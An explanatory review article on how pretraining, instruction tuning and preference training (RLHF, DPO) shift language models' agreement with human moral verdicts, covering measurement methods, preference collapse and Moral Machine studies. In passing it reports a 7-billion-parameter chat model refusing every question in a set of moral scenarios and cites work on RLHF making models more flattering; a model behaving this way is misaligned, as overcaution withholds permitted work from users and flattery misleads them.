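# How model scale, instruction tuning and RLHF change agreement with human moral judgments

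## Training stages, human verdicts and ways to measure agreement

Large language models are programs that continue text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on them, and people ask these chatbots moral questions, like whether it was wrong to skip a sister's wedding or whether it is acceptable to lie to a dying parent. The replies often contain verdicts, which researchers in psychology and computer science have compared with people's. How closely the two match depends on the model's size, on its training after it learned from raw text and, more than one might expect, on how researchers measure agreement.

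One claim that needs testing is that training on human preferences brings models closer to the majority's moral view, but also hides how much people disagree and moves the models toward the views of particular demographic groups.

### From raw text to chatbot

A model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. "Scale" usually means the number of parameters together with the amount of training text and computing power. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction for researchers, summarizes the standard finding that more of each improves performance. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well models predict the answers of groups of people, tested 45 models with between half a billion and 405 billion parameters. Larger models are often trained with more text and computing power too, so comparing a small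 model with a large one seldom isolates the effect of parameter count.

Pretraining, the first stage, trains a model on trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. A token is a word or a piece of one. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In Barolo's illustration, the model might give "participants" 8% and "women" 6% after "The study found that", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. This reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The result is a base model, which continues text instead of answering questions, so it may follow a question about adultery with a reply or with more questions about adultery.

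This loss affects the moral verdicts a model learns. Suppose that in the training text seven writers in ten follow a certain story with "that's fine" and three with "that's wrong". The average loss is lowest when the model gives the two replies probabilities of 70% and 30%, and a more confident split raises it. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) make this argument about internet users in general in *Position*, a paper on how AI systems might serve people who disagree. They add that repeated passes over the same text, or wording that hints at which reply is coming, complicate the argument. Training therefore pushes a base model somewhat towards reproducing the spread of opinion in its text, where people who post more have more weight.

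Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Its usual first stage is instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses the same loss as pretraining but trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. Barolo reports that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this kind, used roughly 13,000 human-written examples, while modern systems often use millions, some of them machine-written. The resulting model responds to a question by answering it.

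Preference training needs comparisons instead of examples. For a prompt *x* there are two responses, and somebody has marked one of them, *y₁*, as better than the other, *y₂*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number *r*. They fit it so that the probability of a person's preferring *y₁* equals σ(*r*(*x*, *y₁*) − *r*(*x*, *y₂*)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the parameters to maximize

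average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the starting model's, and β controls how strongly that movement is penalized. For a fixed reward, the optimum multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by an exponential function of the reward. The theoretical worry about unanimity arises from this result. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, each measured against the starting model. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models' expressed values change during post-training, presents both objectives.

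According to Barolo, annotators choose the more helpful or accurate response, and some developers take their comparisons from Reddit upvotes or other AI models. Training therefore rewards a moral verdict mostly as part of a preferred response, whatever the reason for the preference.

Newer models also go through reasoning training, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They write out intermediate steps before answering and receive a reward when the answer passes a check, such as whether a sum is correct or a program runs as it should. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so any effect of this stage on moral verdicts should be mostly a side effect. However, *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family, also describes reinforcement learning on prompts from non-verifiable domains.

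The order of the stages also varies between models. Olmo 3 goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For Apertus 1.5, another open model, *Represented but misread* (2026) lists SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. The developers' report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), adds that they ran the reinforcement learning in two versions, one without written-out thinking and one that mixed prompts with and without it. They built the released models on the mixed version. "RLHF" in a paper from 2023 and "post-training" in one from 2026 may therefore refer to quite different training.

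Measuring the effect of a training stage therefore requires a base model and the post-trained model made from it. A checkpoint after every stage is better still. *Represented but misread* could use such checkpoints for three base models, and Olmo 3 also has a version that applies reinforcement learning to the base model without instruction tuning. Outsiders can usually see only the final version of a closed model.

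### Whose verdicts count as human

Human verdicts come from several places, and none of them is humanity.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, took 62 moral stories from four papers on psychology experiments. The stories had been written to vary one or a few factors, such as whether the harm was avoidable. They then collected 25 new yes-or-no answers to each story on a crowdsourcing platform. For 29 stories, between 40% and 60% of the answers were yes, so nearly half the set has no clear majority for a model to agree with.

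Many other datasets come from crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. For *MM-SCALE* (2026), which pairs scenarios with images, workers rated moral acceptability from 1 to 5. They had to be in the United States or the United Kingdom and have more than 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%.

Human verdicts also come from forums, especially Reddit's r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and strangers judge it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) explains the codes that commenters use: YTA (the poster is in the wrong), NTA (the poster is not), ESH (everyone is), NAH (nobody is) and INFO (the story lacks needed information). Scruples, an early dataset built from the forum, has 32,000 dilemmas and 625,000 judgments, according to *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026). Commenters choose the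 forum, the post and whether to comment, so they are not a random sample.

Forum data bring two further problems, and Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had to deal with both in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. First, models are trained on Reddit, so a model may have memorized the thread. The team had a model rewrite each post in neutral terms, then discarded every post that the model still identified as coming from the forum in any of three tries. Only 7.2% of the posts remained, leaving 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgments, an average of 32 each. Second, the verdicts are unbalanced. In the raw data 63% of them cleared the poster, so a model that always answered "acceptable" would probably score fairly well if it were judged only on how often it matched the majority.

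Survey panels provide the most carefully collected human verdicts. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used 1,498 questions from the American Trends Panel of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. Thousands of respondents answered each poll, and Pew weights their answers to correct for groups that the sample over- or under-represents. The human figure for a question is the weighted share who chose each answer, either among all respondents or within one of 60 demographic groups. But the questions cover public issues in general, from guns to privacy, and many are only loosely moral.

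Santurkar and colleagues treat alignment as dependent on whose views a model is compared with, and point out that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. That seems right, so the claim that a model agrees with human moral judgment is incomplete unless it includes which people are meant. Hu and colleagues specify this in their prompts by telling the model which sample to predict, in as much detail as "Amazon Mechanical Turk worker based in the United States".

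### Scoring one case in five ways

For example, if 70% of the people in a sample call an act acceptable and 30% do not, that split is the human verdict distribution. A base model might assign "acceptable" a probability of 45%, while the post-trained model made from it might assign 100%.

| Measure | Base model (45%) | Post-trained model (100%) | Closer to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | wrong | right | post-trained |
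| Absolute difference in proportions | 0.25 | 0.30 | base |
| Cross-entropy (best possible: 0.61) | 0.74 | infinite | base |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.22 | 0.41 | base |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.25 | 0.30 | base |

Majority agreement is the share of cases in which the model's most likely verdict is the one most people give. Here the base model disagrees with the majority and the post-trained model agrees. Nie and colleagues use a stricter version with a third category, "ambiguous", for anything between 40% and 60%. This version penalizes a model that is certain where people split evenly, but it still treats 70% and 100% as the same answer.

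The other four measure distributional agreement, or how close the two splits are. Russo and colleagues use the simplest measure, the absolute difference between the share of people who say "acceptable" and the model's share. The difference is 0.25 for the base model and 0.30 for the post-trained model, which reverses the ranking. Both measures are valid, but the post-trained model is better for finding the common answer, while the base model is slightly better for finding how contested the act is.

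Cross-entropy, the pretraining loss, can also be used to score agreement. With human shares *p* and model shares *q*, it is −Σ *p* log *q*, summed over the possible verdicts. It heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The post-trained model gave zero probability to a verdict that 30% of people hold, so its score is infinite; if it had given 99% to the majority verdict and 1% to the other, the score would have been 1.39. Even a perfect match doesn't score zero. It scores the entropy of the human distribution, a measure of how spread out the verdicts are, which is 0.61 for a 70/30 split and 0.33 for 90/10. A raw average can therefore look worse just because a dataset has more disputed cases. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the report on a competition in predicting human disagreement, cites work on the counterintuitive behavior of cross-entropy and uses other distances instead.

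Jensen-Shannon distance avoids the infinity. It takes the average *m* of the two distributions, measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each from *m*, averages the two results and takes the square root:

JSD = √( ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*) ), where KL(*p* ‖ *m*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*).

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) uses Jensen-Shannon distance because it is symmetric and stays between 0 and 1 (with logarithms to base 2). In the example, the post-trained model is slightly worse by absolute difference but almost twice as far off by Jensen-Shannon distance, which adds a penalty when a model gives no probability to a view that people hold. A headline finding about how badly post-training hurts distributional agreement can therefore depend a good deal on the choice of measure.

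Wasserstein distance compares distributions over ordered answers. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it moves. Santurkar and colleagues use it because it takes the order of the answers into account. Suppose everyone answers "A great deal". A measure that ignores order gives the same score to a model that puts all its probability on "A fair amount", which is nearly right, and one that puts it all on "Not at all", which is as wrong as possible. On a four-point scale, the Wasserstein distance divided by its maximum is 0.33 for the first model and 1 for the second. With only two answers, it carries the same information as the absolute difference, as *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) notes, which is why those rows of the table match.

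A small change in the human figure would reverse the ranking in this example. The halfway point between the models' 45% and 100% is 72.5%, so if 73% of people had called the act acceptable, the post-trained model would have been closer on the absolute difference as well. With 25 respondents, as in *MoCa*, the standard error on a share of 70% is about 9 percentage points, far more than the 2.5 points separating 70% from the halfway point. Averaging over many cases reduces this noise but does not correct a biased sample. Suppose the 70% comes from two equally large groups, one at 90% acceptance and the other at 50%, and a forum draws three quarters of its commenters from the first. The human figure becomes 80%, and the post-trained model is now closer, with a difference of 0.20 against 0.35, although neither model has changed.

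The mix of cases matters in a similar way. A model that always puts 100% on the majority verdict has an error equal to the minority's share, which is 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do. A dataset full of easy cases will therefore make the model look better.

A "model" that gave 50% on every question would miss by 0.20 here and beat both other models on every distance in the table, even though its answers would contain no information about moral judgments. This is a real concern for base models. *SimBench* guards against it by scoring each model relative to this even split, so zero means no better than a blind guess and a negative score means worse. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) adds another safeguard, the rank correlation between the model's uncertainty and the spread of human votes. This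 measure gives no credit to a model that is equally unsure about every question, but gives some to an overconfident model that is slightly less sure where people disagree.

### Reading a verdict off a model

The 45% and the 100% have so far been taken as given. Obtaining them is a separate problem, and the solution differs between the two kinds of model.

Base models follow instructions so poorly that their free completions are hard to interpret, according to *Look at the Text* (2024), so researchers read their verdicts from token probabilities. They print the question with lettered options, end the prompt where the letter should come and look up the probability of each letter as the next token. Santurkar and colleagues drop all other tokens and the option to refuse, then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Dropping the other tokens can discard very little probability. Hu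 and colleagues found that even a half-billion-parameter model put about 98% of its probability on the offered letters.

Those probabilities may not express an opinion. Models can favor the option labeled A regardless of its content. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) adjusted models' answers to US census survey questions for this bias and found them far closer to an even split than to the answers of any group of people. So the base model's 45% alone can't show whether it reflects a divided public or a near-random answer.

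The natural method for a chat model is to ask many times and count the answers. Russo and colleagues prompted each model once for every human judgment in their data. The counts depend heavily on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 the model samples words with the probabilities it computed. Lower values favor the most probable word more strongly, and at 0 the model picks it every time. A model with a 55/45 split in favor of the one-word answer "acceptable" will therefore produce it 100 times out of 100 at temperature 0, entirely because of the setting. Russo and colleagues report results at temperature 1, where the match with people was better. Sampling also creates differences by chance. With 32 draws from each of two identical 70/30 sources, the measured shares would still differ by about 0.09 on average.

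First-token probabilities can misrepresent a chat model's written answers, which makes it hard to use one method for all models. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the option with the highest first-token probability with the option the model chose in its written reply, using opinion questions from the Santurkar dataset. The two disagreed 66.2% of the time for Llama2-7b-Chat and 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter version. When a chat model opens with "Sure" or declines to answer, the probability of the letter "C" is a poor guide to its reply. The 7-billion-parameter model refused every question in a standard set of moral scenarios, but the first-token method still produced answers for it. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) found that even when the first word is a clear yes or no, most models'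 probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

A third method is to ask the model to state percentages. Hu and colleagues found that stated percentages were more accurate than token probabilities for every instruction-tuned model they checked, often by a wide margin. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that they were also generally more accurate than repeated sampling, except for models trained specially on data about human behavior. Stated distributions and repeated sampling can give very different results. When *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) requested a distribution over travel destinations, a single reply covered 34 or 35 places, whereas repeated requests for one destination produced almost no variation.

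But a stated percentage is a forecast of what people would say. A chat model could output "acceptable" 100 times in a row for the same act and also correctly estimate that 30% of people would object. The repeated verdicts would suggest that post-training had erased the disagreement, even though the estimate still fully reflects it.

Base and chat models are hard to compare when their judgments are measured differently. Hu and colleagues used token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for tuned models. This suits each kind of model, but any difference between them then mixes the effect of training with the effect of the method. Nie and colleagues took yes/no probabilities from completion models and printed labels from chat models, and they warn readers not to compare the two. Bhatia and colleagues used the same method for every checkpoint. They sampled five written responses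 per question, adding the word "Response:" to help get answers from base models, and had GPT-4o classify the stance of each. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of training, but the results depend on rambling responses from base models and on GPT-4o's classifications. A result found with two methods is more trustworthy than a large effect found with only one.

### Three kinds of pluralism

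Distributional agreement is only one way for a model to do justice to disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three.

- A model is *distributionally pluralistic* with respect to a population if it gives each answer as often as that population does. In the worked example it would say "acceptable" 70% of the time.
- It is *steerably pluralistic* if, given a perspective such as a religion or an ethical theory, it produces the response that follows from it. Told to answer as someone in the 30%, it would call the act unacceptable.
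- It is *Overton pluralistic* if its output covers every reasonable answer to the question. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive though inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Here a single reply would set out both verdicts.

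A model can meet one of these three standards and fail another. The post-trained model that always says "acceptable" fails the distributional test, but it may still steer well and may write a fair account of both sides when the format allows one. Most of the measures above would miss this because they force a choice between fixed options.

People may not want distributional pluralism from an adviser. If 70% of people judged some behaviour acceptable, a perfectly distributional model would tell seven in ten users with the same story that they had behaved acceptably, and tell the other three that they had not. It would also repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, a limitation that Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. They consider it useful for simulating populations and piloting surveys. Overton pluralism requires somebody to decide which answers are reasonable, and a bad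 decision produces false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that current post-training reduces distributional pluralism, and their small before-and-after comparison mostly supports this.

### What the evidence has to settle

The claim about preference training breaks into parts that need different evidence.

- Does majority agreement rise with model size alone, before any post-training? Only comparisons within one family of models, trained the same way, come near to an answer.
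- Within matched pairs, does post-training bring the majority verdict closer and push the distribution further away? And does that hold when researchers read both models by the same method?
- Is the damage confined to cases on which people really disagree? The arithmetic of the minority share predicts that it should be worst there.
- Which stage is responsible? Instruction tuning always comes before preference training in the usual pipeline, so a comparison of the two end points cannot tell them apart.
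- Toward whose views do the verdicts move, and is the cause the method or simply the people and texts behind the data?
- Does a post-trained model still hold the range of human verdicts internally, so that steering or a request for percentages can bring it out?

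## Why preference training can turn a majority into near-unanimity

Each training stage pushes a model toward whatever would score best on that stage's objective. For a moral case with two possible verdicts, we can find that optimum with simple algebra and so predict how each stage should change a divided verdict before looking at any real model. Real training stops short of the optimum, sometimes well short.

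### The spread of verdicts in text

A base model minimizes its average loss by copying the 70/30 split in the earlier story. If it gives "that's fine" the probability *q*, its average loss is −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*). The slope is zero where 0.7/*q* = 0.3/(1 − *q*), which means *q* = 0.7. The same holds for any split, because cross-entropy is the entropy of the verdicts in the text plus the KL divergence between those verdicts and the model's. Training can reduce only the divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match.

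A base model's training text is not a sample of any population. Suppose 80% of people accept some act, but the 20% who object write about it eight times as often. Two thirds of the written verdicts are then objections, and a base model that fits its text perfectly would usually produce the minority's verdict. Developers also filter the text, most people never publish an opinion, and a written verdict may belong to a character in a novel. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that adding text from a chosen population would improve the match with that population, but they also ask which population would be right for a general assistant like ChatGPT, a question with no obvious answer.

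### One target answer per prompt

Instruction tuning uses the same loss with a very different result, because its data usually contain one response per prompt. If that response is "that's fine", then "fine" has a 100% share of the data for that prompt, and by the algebra above, the loss is lowest when the model gives "fine" a probability of 100%. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) states the general result that a model free to assign any probabilities would give the single target answer a probability of one.

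The spread is missing here because of the data, not the training loss. If a hundred different people answered one dilemma, SFT on their answers would teach the model their split. Actual datasets probably fall in between, since different writers may answer similar dilemmas differently, and a model that can't tell the dilemmas apart will learn something like the mixture. But writers who follow one company's guidelines are likely to disagree less than the public does.

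### From a 60/40 vote to a reward

Suppose a hundred annotators compare two replies to the same story. Reply A calls the act acceptable, reply B calls it wrong, and sixty annotators prefer A. Developers pool the comparisons, so the reward model gets no information about who preferred which reply. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers A as σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where *r*_A and *r*_B are the replies' rewards, so the odds are exp(*r*_A − *r*_B). The best fit matches the vote, so exp(*r*_A − *r*_B) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the reward gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

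The 60/40 vote could still be recovered from the two rewards, but the reason for the split could not. A gap of 0.41 fits sixty people who firmly favor A and forty who firmly favor B just as well as it fits a hundred people who are all torn and would each choose A six times in ten. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe an annotator's identity as "hidden context", meaning information that affects the comparisons but is missing from the reward model.

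With more than two replies, the reply with the highest reward may not be the one most annotators like best. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each reply by its average probability of beating another. For example, a balanced reply C, "you both had a point", could join replies A and B. If sixty annotators rank the replies A, C, B and forty rank them C, B, A, then A beats each of the others 60% of the time and scores 0.6. Reply C beats A 40% of the time and B every time, so it scores 0.7 and gets the highest reward, even though sixty annotators ranked A first.

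### From a reward to a verdict

RLHF then trains the language model to maximize average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Here β is an inverse temperature, so a higher β weakens the penalty and increases the pressure toward high reward. The earlier RLHF formula instead multiplied the penalty by β. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) and most later DPO papers also do this, so a β of 0.1 in their notation is a β of 10 here.

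Write π₀(*y*) for the starting model's probability of a reply *y* and π(*y*) for the new one. The new probabilities must add up to one, which brings in a Lagrange multiplier λ. Differentiating with respect to π(*y*) and setting the result to zero gives

*r*(*y*) − (1/β) × (ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Everything except the reward and the two probabilities is the same for every reply, so ln π(*y*) = ln π₀(*y*) + β*r*(*y*) + a constant, and therefore

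π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(β*r*(*y*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum that makes the probabilities total one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the same steps. Physicists know the result as the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had it by the mid-2000s and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

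When A and B are the only options, the normalizing constant *Z* cancels out of the odds. Training then multiplies the odds of A by exp(β × the reward gap). For a 60/40 vote in favor of A, this factor is 1.5 to the power β.

| A's share before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 97% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

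A model that starts evenly split between two verdicts reproduces the annotators' split exactly at β = 1. At β = 10 it gives the majority verdict 98% of the time, although only 60% of annotators chose it. DPO has the same optimum, so these numbers apply to it too. β = 10 is not an extreme value, since Rafailov and colleagues ran DPO with settings equivalent to 0.2, 1, 10 and 20. But values from different projects are hard to compare, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

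Preference training can also move a model from the minority answer to the majority one. A model that starts at 20% for A passes 50% at a β of about 3.4, where 1.5 to the power β passes 4, and reaches 94% at β = 10. At β = 5 it is at 65%, much closer to the annotators' 60% than where it began. Moderate preference training can therefore improve both majority agreement and distributional agreement if the base model favored the minority answer. A model that starts at 1% still favors the minority answer at β = 10.

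If the annotators split exactly evenly, the reward gap is zero and the odds don't change, whatever β is. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about any two equally rewarded replies, between which the trained model keeps the starting model's preference. The paper also argues more broadly, with mathematics and experiments, that common settings such as a weak penalty have an optimum with a single peak. If that is right, a better optimization algorithm would not restore the lost diversity, because the collapsed model is the correct solution to the problem that developers set.

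The two-reply example is a simplification, because a model can word each verdict in thousands of ways. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a theoretical study of why models become more flattering, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that the direction of change depends on the average of exp(β*r*) over all the replies of each kind. At high β, a few replies with unusually high rewards can largely determine that average. Suppose a model starts evenly split, and every "acceptable" reply has a reward of 0. Of the "wrong" replies, 99% have a reward of −0.1 and 1% are so well written that they have a reward of 1. The "wrong" replies have a lower average reward, and at β = 1 their share falls to 48%. At β = 10, the few well-written replies raise it to above 99%.

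### Preference collapse and proposed remedies

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences. Without a KL penalty, a 51/49 vote is enough to cause this, because average reward is highest when the model always gives the reply that slightly more people prefer. They calculate that with the penalty at β = 10, a reply preferred by just over 70% of people gets a probability of more than 99%.

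Their main complaint, however, is about the starting model. At β = 1, the trained model's odds are the starting model's odds times the annotators' odds, so the result matches the vote only if the model began evenly split. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts only if carefully tuned. The two accounts are compatible. In the table above, the starting model causes all the errors in the β = 1 column, and the pressure toward reward causes all those in the 50% row.

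Xiao and colleagues also looked for collapse in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They sampled pairs of replies and found that the starting model very often gave one reply nearly all of the pair's probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer replies are usually much less probable. The result is therefore weak evidence about moral verdicts. A model could give one particular sentence a tiny probability and still give the verdict "acceptable" half the time in other words.

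Xiao and colleagues' remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy. The optimal probability of a reply *y* is then exp(*r*(*y*)) divided by the sum of that quantity over all replies, so a 60/40 vote gives 60/40 probabilities whatever the starting model's probabilities were. But nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and an entropy bonus encourages the model to spread probability over them. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, exceeded 2,300, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. They therefore applied the bonus only to replies that were already reasonably probable under the starting model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

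This version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. The Llama figure is for β = 1; at β = 10, where collapse should be worst, the best improvement was 13%. The target was not people's own preferences, and the data were general dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The corrected models also typically had lower entropy than the ordinary RLHF models, so matching preferences between pairs of replies did not make the output more varied overall.

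*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward with a weighted set of reward functions. The weights are fitted so that, for each pair of replies, the functions that score one reply higher have a total weight equal to the share of annotators who favor it. For the 60/40 vote, one function with a weight of 0.6 would score A higher, and another with a weight of 0.4 would score B higher. Developers then train a separate model on each function. Each model may give the same answer almost every time, but a system that picks between them at random in those proportions will give A about 60% of the time. The system could also show users both replies or let them choose a model.

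Halpern and colleagues measure error as the average squared difference between the two shares. A single reward function can only rank A above or below B, so its error on this pair is at least 0.16. They prove that reaching an average error of ε takes a number of functions proportional to 1/ε, however many annotators there are. They also prove that removing outlying functions reduces accuracy only slightly. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, but their approximate sets had lower error than the best possible single function.

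The method doesn't require annotators' identities, which is convenient but means it can't track which verdicts came from the same person. If 100 people judge two stories and split 60/40 on each, the same sixty people may be in both majorities, or as few as twenty may be. The pooled votes are identical either way, so the fitted functions can get every share right and still combine verdicts into outlooks that nobody holds. In Dierking and colleagues' stance-distribution matching, developers choose the target shares themselves instead of inferring them from votes.

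### When the result fails to hold

The formula describes the end point of training, and Shapira and colleagues note that PPO is designed to approximate it when training runs close to convergence. Developers often stop earlier, which leaves the model somewhere between its starting point and the optimum, much as if β had been lower. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the bias but object that the target stays the same, so more training still means more distortion. Even at the optimum, the minority verdict keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this for any model that starts with no zero probabilities and trains with a KL penalty. But if a chatbot runs at temperature 0, a verdict with a probability of 2% never appears.

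Recruiting more varied annotators changes the vote but not the formula. If the vote moves from 80/20 to 60/40, an evenly split model at β = 5 ends at 88% instead of 99.9%. At 51/49 it would end at 55%. Variety therefore helps much more when it brings the vote close to even. These figures assume that the reward model learns the right gap. When only one person labels each comparison, the reward model has to infer a 60/40 split from labels on similar stories, and if it memorizes individual labels instead, it will exaggerate the gap. Xiao and colleagues warn that reward models typically overfit in this way. A stronger KL penalty can then partly correct the exaggeration.

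Annotators may also choose replies for clarity or tact rather than for the verdict. If they do, and replies with either verdict are equally clear and tactful, the reward gap between the verdicts is near zero and training should leave the model's split roughly unchanged.

They may instead prefer balanced replies. In the three-reply example, the fitted reward of the balanced reply C is about 0.3 higher than A's. A model that starts with equal probabilities for the replies ends up giving C a probability of about 95% at β = 10. Its replies are again nearly unanimous, but now they tell the user there are two sides. Sorensen and colleagues expect balanced answers to emerge to the degree that users prefer them, but cite evidence that people's liking for assertive replies works against this.

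### Three predictions

The first prediction is that preference training should bring a model closer to the public on cases where most people agree. Suppose 95% of both the public and the annotators call an act wrong, and the base model gives that verdict 80% of the time. After training at β = 5, the model would give it almost every time, which reduces its distance from the public from 15 percentage points to 5. Few people would object to the loss of variety in its answers. Rafailov and colleagues point out that nobody wants a model to assert a common misconception half the time because half of people believe it. The comparison with moral verdicts is reasonable where dissent comes mostly from careless reading, but much weaker where thoughtful people disagree.

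On questions that divide the public, preference training should reduce the model's agreement with people. A model that starts at 50% on a 60/40 question is 10 points from the public. At β = 10 it gives the majority verdict 98% of the time, which is 38 points away. The exceptions should be questions on which the base model strongly favored the minority verdict. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, the size of the shift scales with *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the base model's probability for a verdict. That product is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.05 for 95/5, so for similar reward gaps, the verdicts on which the base model was least certain should move most.

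The third prediction is that the people who supply the comparisons determine which view the model moves toward. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most of them prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which harms the students who need it. The same can happen with moral judgments. If the public favors A by 60/40 but the annotators favor B by 60/40, an evenly split base model trained at β = 10 gives A less than 2% of the time, so it is nearly unanimous for the public's minority view. If the annotators are evenly divided, the model keeps the lean it learned from its pretraining text.

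## Model size and agreement on self-driving-car dilemmas

Those predictions are about post-training, but a model's size may also affect its moral judgments. Two large comparisons, one of 52 models and one of 75 model configurations, both tested for an effect of size with dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model has to choose who dies.

### The Moral Machine and its nine factors

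The questions come from the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues report in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) that visitors from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions there. In each dilemma, a self-driving car either stays on course or swerves. Each outcome kills one group of characters and spares another, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they think is better.

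Most dilemmas test one of six contrasts between the groups: humans versus pets, more versus fewer characters, young versus old, high versus low status, fit versus large, and female versus male. The website also randomly varies three other factors, for a total of nine: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

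The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of a factor is the difference it makes to a group's chance of survival, averaged over the other features of the dilemma. Suppose 2,000 dilemmas set young people against elderly people. Respondents spare the young in 775 of the 1,000 dilemmas where staying on course kills the elderly, and in 715 of the 1,000 where it kills the young. The young survive in 1,490 of the 2,000 dilemmas, or 74.5%, and the elderly in 25.5%, so the AMCE for age is 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49.

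The same answers give an AMCE for inaction. Respondents let the car stay on course 775 + 285 = 1,060 times, or 53%, so the AMCE is 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06. The counts are made up, but the AMCEs of 0.49 for age and 0.06 for inaction match Awad and colleagues' data. The slight preference for inaction doesn't distort the age figure, because staying on course kills each age group equally often.

People most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had weak preferences for inaction and for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

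Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, turned the dilemmas into text and put them to four models, which had to reply "Case 1" or "Case 2". A model's answers give it nine AMCEs of its own, *m*₁ to *m*₉. The later studies compare these with the human values, *h*₁ to *h*₉, using the ordinary straight-line distance:

*D* = √( (*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)² ).

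A model that matched people on eight of the nine factors but had an AMCE of 0.79 for age would have a distance of 0.30. A model that chose at random would have an AMCE of zero on all nine factors and a distance of about 1.1 from the human values, so any model with a larger distance agrees with people less than random choice does.

### A slow decline in distance

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) compared 52 models with human preferences. Proprietary models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters came relatively close to those preferences. Among the open models, agreement increased with size. Updates didn't reliably increase agreement, and some new versions agreed with people less than the versions they replaced.

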